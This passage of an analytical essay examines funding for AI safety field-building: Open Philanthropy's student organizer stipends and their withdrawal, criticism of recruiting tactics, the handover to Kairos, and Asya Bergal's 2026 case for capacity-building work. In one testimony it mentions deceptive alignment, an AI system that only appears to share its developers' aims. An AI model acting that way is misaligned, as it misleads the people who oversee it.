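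The pay was high for a student club. Open Philanthropy at first offered American undergraduates the equivalent of a full-time salary of $45,000 to $80,000 a year, or roughly $22 to $40 an hour. It later lowered the range to $21 to $27 an hour. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less.

Some critics thought the groups themselves were the problem. *Bad omens in current community building*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, described organizers who read from scripts and logged conversations with students in a contact database without asking them. The essay raised the concern that groups were trying to persuade newcomers instead of helping them think. In its example, Bob arrives at university hoping somebody will tell him what to do, and the arguments persuade him at once. Alice, who has heard clever arguments for many strange ideas, raises objections, gets no real answer and loses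 interest. A group that measures success by the number of committed members will prefer Bob and will rarely find out why Alice left.

Banerjee (2023), a former president of Columbia University's group, described the same thing in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. At the end of an introductory course, Banerjee asked five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two global health and one climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, but Banerjee pushed them toward conferences and advanced courses and did not follow up with the other three. Retreats made matters worse, because newcomers spent days hearing confident claims that they had no time to check. Banerjee came home from one a convinced longtermist and began to doubt only months later.

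Banerjee acknowledged that this account might overstate discussion leaders' influence, since people may stay because their views already matched. The account also comes mainly from one university. But the pressure it describes is easy to explain because, as one person replied, an organizer can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than students who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. Zabel had worried about the same bias among grantmakers.

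The team had partly anticipated the complaint. Bergal wrote in 2022 that organizers should above all be open-minded, seek the truth and understand their subject, and that ambitious organizers without these qualities could do more harm than timid ones. Bergal also preferred groups with a small core and serious discussions to groups that mostly tried to grow. By then, the team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. Choosing careful organizers should help, but it does not remove their incentive to produce recruits. Funding groups that are openly about AI safety addresses a different part of the complaint, because students who join one at least know which problem it wants them to work on. The group can still handle their objections badly.

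Banerjee also called the pay "outrageous", saying that other clubs relied on volunteers, that most organizers Banerjee knew of came from wealthy families, and that the money had not made Banerjee take the job more seriously. Banerjee proposed paying only students who needed it, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour if the team's exit survey found that pay helped somewhat.

### The decision to stop

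Rose (2024) announced two changes that December in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. After the end of the year, effective altruism groups would have to apply to CEA for funding, as they had before 2022. The team would keep funding other groups, mostly ones about AI safety, but would accept no new applications from student organizers for stipends. It would still pay for food, events and retreats, and for non-students who organized full-time. In January 2025, Rose corrected the announcement to add that graduate students could still receive stipends for organizing these other groups, which had been left out by oversight. Rose explained that paying graduate students is less unusual and that their time is generally worth more.

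Rose said the funding moved to CEA because small grants to student groups take a lot of effort to do well, and because CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew the groups better. But CEA took over only part of what the team had funded. It covered expenses and the two existing full-time organizers, and put off a decision about part-time pay, citing its limited capacity and the drawbacks Rose had described. For effective altruism groups, the transfer ended part-time pay for graduate students too, at least temporarily.

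In the team's surveys of organizers it had funded, stipends on average increased motivation, hours worked and self-reported effectiveness by a substantive but not enormous amount. Some respondents could not have organized without them. But organizers also reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or said that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Rose found it unusual for groups in other fields to pay undergraduates for part-time organizing.

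Rose called the decision difficult and explained it partly in terms of "weirdness points", the idea that listeners tolerate only so much strangeness from one person, so advocates should save it for what matters. By this reasoning, students who already have to explain unusual views about AI or charity would be better off not having to defend their pay too. The team had taken the opposite position in 2022, when Zabel said it generally preferred explaining an unconventional choice to giving up a good one for fear of disapproval. She had also expected pay to look less odd in AI safety groups, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs, but the new policy ended undergraduate stipends there as well.

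Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Rose's post. He argued that if stipends are among the best uses of the money, dropping them to look frugal is wasteful, because the same good will cost more elsewhere. He also argued that organizers could previously say simply that the funder paid them because it was cost-effective, but would now have to say that the club's own principles favored paying them and the funder gave in because people found it weird. Habryka thought people respect consistent principles, and he expected the decision to damage the funder's reputation in the long run.

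Zach Stein-Perlman answered that this was circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be betraying its principles only if it believed the change did less good overall, including its effects on reputation, and it plainly did not believe that. If it had misjudged those effects, that was an ordinary mistake. Habryka replied that the same reasoning could excuse misdescribing the movement's principles whenever that led people to act better. He also thought that withholding pay because students would not understand cost-effectiveness was a bad start, since the club exists to teach them about it.

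Stein-Perlman has the stronger argument on the narrow point. A student group's main product is interested students, so if pay puts students off, that loss belongs in the calculation. The charge of deception is also weak, because the funder published its reason. Another commenter, David T, raised the remaining factual question of whether any extra work organizers do when paid is worth the money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group would draw in 12 committed students a year without stipends. If stipends raise the organizers' output by a third but put off a quarter of the students they reach, the group still ends up with 12, and the funder has spent money without gaining any students. If stipends put off only a twentieth, the group ends up with about 15.

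The team's surveys cannot settle which case is closer to the truth, because the respondents were organizers rating the effect of their own pay for the funder that provided it. They could also only guess about the students who stayed away. Habryka said Open Philanthropy staff had earlier described university groups as much more cost-effective than most of their grants. That would be a reason to fund groups, but it does not show how much of the groups' value depended on stipends.

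### Students who need the money

A commenter named Jason suggested keeping stipends for organizers in financial need and capping them at typical campus wages. Students could show need through financial aid or by giving up a paid job. Running a group helps people get jobs in a competitive field, so unpaid organizing favors students whose families can support them.

In the discussion of CEA's plans, an organizer named Weronika said a part-time grant was the main thing that allowed her to start her group, which she ran alone. Another commenter guessed that few organizers depended on the money. A third replied that hardship should not be the test for funding, citing a survey in which 56 percent of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs, averaging 14.5 hours a week. That is near the upper end of the hours most funded organizers worked, so for many students, running a group takes time they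 could otherwise spend on a paid job.

Jason's proposal would cost less than the old program and would help the students who lost most. It would not remove the awkwardness that worried Rose, since some organizers would still be paid and have to disclose their finances to get the money. Still, replacing a student's wages from the campus library is easier to defend than paying an unusually high rate for running a club. Rose does not discuss the option in her announcement.

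### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit that already mentored their organizers. The team said it still valued the groups as much as before and that Kairos could support them more actively.

Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, set out the new terms. Each group gets $500 to start with, and further money based on a budget its organizers draw up with a mentor. Organizers of groups without their own legal entity pay with a card that has a spending limit, so the money no longer passes through their bank accounts. Only selected graduate students may receive stipends. Groups should get about as much funding as before.

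The money still comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2026, Kairos announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years for its student group support, research training program, workshops and a planned incubator for new organizations. Its support for student groups had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Kairos now wants to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups, which would bring back paid organizing as a professional job.

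### Dependence on one funder

Handing programs to other organizations spreads the work of choosing grantees, but it does not make the field independent if one funder pays for most of it. The team faced this problem in 2023 with EA Funds, which collects donations and distributes them through several specialized funds. The team had referred applicants from its 2021 call to two of these, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and Max Daniel later chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund while also working there. Zabel supervised both. She also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised its head. An applicant who wanted a second opinion might therefore get one from a fund whose chair worked for Open Philanthropy.

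In August 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy announced a separation. Both chairs would step down, and a board member from outside Open Philanthropy would take over Zabel's meetings. EA Funds hoped this would keep projects from depending on one funder and make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Some of its fund managers thought EA Funds should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight in its decisions than the head of EA Funds or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker considered necessary.

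Open Philanthropy also replaced its fixed grant with a match. For six months it would add $2 to every $1 that others donated, up to $3.5 million per fund. Zabel wrote that this would give more weight to the judgment of donors outside Open Philanthropy, and that nobody should take it as a strong endorsement of the funds. She wanted to support other grantmakers to guard against her team's blind spots, while keeping money for the projects her team thought best. The match excluded very large donors because their money could make the funds more dependent on existing major funders.

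The arrangement gave outside donors more say but did not make the funds financially independent. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money had previously come from sources other than Open Philanthropy, which would provide two of every three dollars under the match. EA Funds expected the fund to raise about $120,000 a month, or $360,000 with the match, and thought it could usefully spend $1 million. Seeking greater independence therefore left a large funding gap and meant spending more time looking for donors.

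Other funders have grown since then. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Macroscopic Ventures, which planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give $20 million to $40 million. Both planned to give much less than Coefficient Giving did that year.

### The refusal of AI Safety Camp

Because Open Philanthropy is such a large funder, people look for hidden reasons behind its refusals. AI Safety Camp, which has put newcomers into research teams since 2017, failed to get money from it. A former participant wrote on the Forum that funding the camp would be "political suicide" because of the public positions of one of the camp's leaders, and added that Open Philanthropy could not even get away with funding university clubs.

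Rose, who had evaluated the Camp, denied this, saying that the leaders' involvement in protests by the group Stop AI had played no part in the decision and that the team had made it before the post the critic cited as evidence. Rose thought it quite unlikely that the team would treat protest on its own as a significant factor when judging a training program. The critic added a link to the denial.

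Rose did not say why the team had refused. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had fairly pointed out that it declines most of the opportunities it sees, for many different reasons, so outsiders cannot infer the reason from a refusal alone. Rose's account is specific and first-hand, and an evaluator at the Long-Term Future Fund had independently found most of the Camp's research plans unexciting, so it is plausible that the team refused on the merits. The critic's remark about university clubs suggests why the political explanation still seemed believable. Open Philanthropy had recently stopped paying undergraduates partly because of how it looked, and people could reasonably wonder whether appearances had affected its other decisions.

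## The 2026 argument that more people should do capacity building

When Rose reviewed the team's call for outreach projects in 2022, applications were scarcer than money. Asya Bergal addressed that shortage in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which her LessWrong author page (abergal) dates to March 10, 2026. The post gives her personal view, and she wrote it because she and her colleagues were much more excited about capacity building than the people who might do it were.

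Bergal's main claim is that many "marginal hires" at large AI safety organizations could found a capacity-building organization or help set the strategy of a new one, and would do more good there. Marginal hires are the people an organization would lose least by not hiring. The organizations she had in mind include METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, and the safety teams at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

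She had made a similar choice. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity building, then moved entirely to capacity building because it seemed several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. She thinks the gap has since narrowed because the opportunities to fund technical research have improved.

### The multiplier argument

In what Bergal calls the naive version of the argument, you can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their career. If the friend agrees, you have almost doubled what you achieve in your life. Bergal says the argument depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can persuade people as able as you are.

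Suppose a year of capacity building brings in *n* people, each does *F* years of direct work that would not otherwise have happened, and a year of their work is worth *q* times a year of yours. Giving up a year of direct work to do this is worthwhile if *n* × *q* × *F* is greater than 1. If you bring in one equally able friend who would not otherwise have entered the field, and they work in it for 30 years, the result is 30. If the friend would have entered anyway and only arrives six months sooner, the result is 0.5, and you would have done more good by spending the year on direct work.

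Bergal argues that her team's surveys suggest people can deliberately influence others' career choices, which could have been too chaotic for that. The surveys make it hard to believe that *n* is zero, but they are much weaker evidence about *F* because they had no comparison group. They provide no evidence about what the recruiters would have achieved in research or policy.

On that last question she offers her intuition, writing that she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and that people could make various plausible cases. She notes that direct work can also bring people in, by showing that there is important work to do.

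Bergal's claim is easier to defend because it is about marginal hires. If METR can replace someone with an applicant who is nearly as good, the field loses only the difference between them. The claim could not hold for everyone, because recruiting is only useful if the recruits eventually do the work. But it also requires that people hired to do research or policy can run organizations, and Bergal gives no evidence that they can.

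She asked four people outside capacity building for their opinions, and the two from Redwood were more guarded than she was. Buck Shlegeris, its chief executive, did not know how many of these hires had the ability, though he thought those who did should strongly consider using it. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue capacity building, but stressed that researchers should spend more time helping with it. A researcher who mentors one day a week gives up much less research than one who leaves, so his version is less risky.

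### The testimonies

Bergal could not publish the surveys' written answers, so she asked nine people how they came to their current work. The clearest case is Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Someone handed him Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015, and he later took degrees in machine learning to prepare for AI safety work. In 2022 he began research with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He joined MATS early in 2023 and concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims. Nobody was building tests for it, so he founded Apollo.

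Hobbhahn says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", which gave him time to develop a research plan and introduced him to his first colleagues. He says the earlier grant mattered because it relieved his worries about money and a stable career. He was already committed to AI safety, so MATS probably added an organization to the field rather than a person, which may be more valuable because Apollo employs other researchers.

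Catherine Brewer, who now makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, describes a smaller effect. Friends in Oxford who already took AI safety seriously sped Brewer up by perhaps six months, and this led to a summer fellowship. Effects of this size can still pass the test above if a recruiter produces more than two a year.

Bergal acknowledges that she cherry-picked the nine to some extent. Three of them have built careers in capacity building, on projects her team has funded. Two others work at Coefficient Giving on technical AI safety and AI governance, so five of the nine have ties to her team or her employer.

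### What she recommends

Bergal divides what has worked into content, groups, training programs and events. A few books, blogs and videos have been enormously influential, but most people who make them should expect a small audience. In her experience, though, programs and events can change people's careers without being exceptionally good. She thinks this is partly because newcomers talk with professionals one-on-one, and partly because meeting others at the same stage makes changing careers a real option rather than an abstract idea.

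She wanted people to propose more of the following:

- Writing and video about AI risk that reaches new audiences
- Retreats where promising students meet professionals
- Events that bring together thoughtful people who disagree about AI, such as the conference The Curve
- Introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics
- Large conferences on AI risk that welcome newcomers, similar to EA Global
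- Programs in the San Francisco Bay Area for people in mid-career

She also advertised jobs, including early positions at Kairos and chief executive of Constellation, a Berkeley research center that houses several AI safety organizations. People unwilling to quit their jobs could start something part-time, as the founders of MATS did while they were full-time students.

*Building the field of AI safety* lists several drawbacks of capacity-building work: lower median pay than in technical roles, no clear career path, and experience that counts for relatively little outside the field. One commenter on Bergal's post said that people fear it is "not a real career" and proposed insurance. The team would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone it had encouraged who failed and could not find another decent job. This would cost at most $120,000 to $300,000 per person, but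 the commenter expected most people to find work within months. If fear of failure is the main obstacle, the insurance would probably persuade more people than another argument about impact.

### Whether newcomers will be useful in time

A commenter on LessWrong guessed that half of the people who began studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter expected AI to surpass top human experts in 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting.

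Bergal answered that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. She accepted that short timelines weaken the case for working with high school students. Another commenter replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, and little of it through research. The first commenter agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications.

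AI has since taken over more research work. In July 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reproduced in Jack Clark's newsletter, that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. They have not yet fully automated it. The research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the important findings.

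In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. They told him that junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code that experienced engineers catch. They expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years, and demand for judgment about what to research to rise.

Under the commenter's forecast, someone who joined in March 2026 and took a year to become useful would have roughly one or two years of research left. A recruiter would then need to bring in about one equally able person a year to justify leaving direct work. A good program can probably recruit that many, but the enormous returns in the naive argument depend on recruits having decades ahead of them. The case for training junior researchers has therefore weakened more than the case for recruiting experienced people or people who will work on policy.

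### Whether recruits end up speeding up AI

People who learn about AI through a safety program can take jobs making AI more capable. One commenter answered this worry with invented figures. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS added 500 to each group, the totals would be 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter thought it very pessimistic to assume that half of the added researchers would work on capabilities.

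However, a better ratio does not necessarily reduce risk. Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and that progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. (This overstates their effect, because progress also depends on computing power.) Adding 5 percent more of them brings the danger almost six months closer. Safety researchers would still complete about 14,300 person-years of work before then instead of 10,000. The program helps a great deal if safety depends on the amount of research, but if safety depends on how long governments have to pass laws and set up inspections, the program leaves them almost six months less.

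The real split appears to be much better than the hypothetical one. The commenter cited an analysis of MATS alumni in which 49 percent worked on alignment or control at an organization, 29 percent did alignment research independently and 1.4 percent worked on capabilities. Someone writing on behalf of MATS gave a less favorable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, based on data that follow alumni over time. At that ratio, 1,000 graduates in the example above would bring the danger forward by about six weeks.

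But these counts depend on what qualifies as safety work. Another commenter argued that research on making current systems behave well may help companies deploy them faster without solving the harder problem of controlling far more capable ones. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). Bergal also wants some of Anthropic's safety staff to work elsewhere, but only because she thinks they would do more good there. If Bengio is right, programs should stop counting a job on a leading company's safety team as a success. That would affect two of Bergal's nine examples, who work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

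The broadest version of the objection blames capacity building for the AI companies themselves. One commenter wrote that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to interest people in existential risk, and that counting the companies would probably make those efforts strongly harmful overall. Oliver Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He thought anyone who assigns blame that broadly must also give credit for the existence of a community that has worried about these problems for years. Another reply was that so much money now flows into AI for other reasons that new recruiting can hardly speed up its development.

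Habryka's demand for consistency also applies to the team. If a student group deserves credit when a member becomes a safety researcher years later, it also deserves some blame when a member goes on to build more powerful AI. Habryka thinks some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a program sends people to places that reward helping others understand what is happening, rather than building powerful AI or gaining personal power. By that test, the average effect of capacity building matters less to a funder than its choice of programs.

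### People with other work to do

One reader asked why someone who had spent ten years feeding the homeless or working in public health should move to AI safety. The reader had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to switch, regardless of their skills and interests. Commenters replied that the field also needs recruiters, managers and communications staff, and that many capable people stay away because they underestimate themselves. One commenter mentioned knowing two doctors with public health backgrounds who were doing exceptional work on AI risk.

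The two doctors show that such a move can succeed, but the reader was asking what is lost when someone makes it. The multiplier argument assigns no value to the work recruits give up. This is reasonable for Neel Nanda, another of Bergal's examples, who nearly took a job at a trading firm before joining AI safety. For an experienced public health doctor, the lost work should be subtracted from the gain. Recruiters have little reason to subtract it, because their funder counts the people who join without deducting the work they left.

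### The harms Bergal concedes

In an appendix, Bergal says capacity building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to a wide audience, putting off people who would have been sympathetic, and giving influence to people who make the field worse. She gives Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of substantial harm. Her best guess is that the good has far outweighed the bad, and she expects most efforts by thoughtful, well-informed people to be very positive. She mostly doesn't address the opposing arguments and invites people who hold them to talk with her in person.

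This is the weakest part of the post. Her strongest examples are exceptional people such as Hobbhahn, whose organization may matter more than dozens of ordinary careers. But exceptional people can also do damage on the same scale, and surveys of successful people in the field cannot measure that damage. Her suggestion that skeptics judge each program separately is sensible, but funders have mostly not published the evidence needed to do this.

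### Which people are missing

Christopher Clay criticized the existing programs in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* (2025). After a selective fellowship for school students, Clay spent six months applying unsuccessfully to other fellowships and noticed that nearly all of them trained researchers. Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships, but only three were for people other than researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2 percent of applicants. Clay argued that people chosen for research talent end up running organizations and doing advocacy, while people who would be better at those jobs never get in.

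Some readers with hiring experience disagreed. Clay had compared a researcher who became a manager with a business school graduate who had managed people at a technology company. One reader would choose the researcher, arguing that a good employer can teach management but can't easily teach enough technical understanding to set priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, having once taught technical skills to non-technical people at an effective altruism organization, all of whom dropped out. These are good reasons to want technical people in charge of technical teams, but they don't apply to running a conference or a fellowship.

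In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026), Topaz, agucova and Bates made a similar case with more figures. They argued that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. They expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and programs for everyone else to train around 300. Research jobs often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five are qualified. They based this on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They also used the post to announce a three-month program for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation.

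To count as qualified, though, an applicant needed general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety, so the standard itself may explain some of the shortage. Participants in a separate inquiry, *AI safety is maturing*, suggested that a capable senior professional can learn enough about the field for most generalist jobs in weeks, while professional judgment takes years to develop. In the comments on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one person said they had heard from several others that the field saw experienced candidates as too rigid and rule-bound. Employers could test this by hiring a few experienced outsiders on trial.

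*Talent Constraints in AI Safety (2026)*, a review of about three years of posts on hiring, found shortages of senior researchers, senior operations staff and grantmakers, but no solid evidence of a shortage of founders. The author warned that much of the published information comes from a few sources, chiefly MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and wrote that almost no candidates outside AI safety have experience building a field. A commenter found this last claim astounding, given the tens of thousands of people who organize for environmental, labor and religious movements.

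The shortage of senior researchers complicates Bergal's advice. Teichman's interviewees said organizations turn away promising juniors because too few people can supervise them. According to the figures in *Building the field of AI safety*, just over a thousand people worked full-time on reducing AI risk in 2025, and the research fellowships of 2026 might train about twice that many. If nobody can supervise these fellows, recruiting more people would lead to few additional careers in the field, and moving experienced researchers into full-time capacity building could make the shortage worse. Programs for mid-career professionals, which Bergal also wants, avoid much of this problem.

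### The money from Anthropic

A commenter added that people should start soon because Anthropic's staff and founders would give away large sums once they could sell their shares, and good projects and people would then be scarcer than money. Programs take time to set up, the commenter argued, so someone had to begin before the money came.

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, but most of the money has not arrived. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources. The company put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a fund that has announced no timetable for grants. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with more shares, but restrictions on selling may last up to 180 days. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering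 price. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and they may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their stock.

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities do not expect an immediate windfall, because many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. It is unclear how much will go to AI safety, since groups working on global health and animal welfare are also courting these donors. Even so, 1 percent of the employees' pledges would be $230 million, more than Bergal's team gave away in 2025. A program that starts now could have its first graduates by the time employees can sell. Its organizers would also have to decide how much to rely on donors whose wealth rises and falls with the share price of an AI company.
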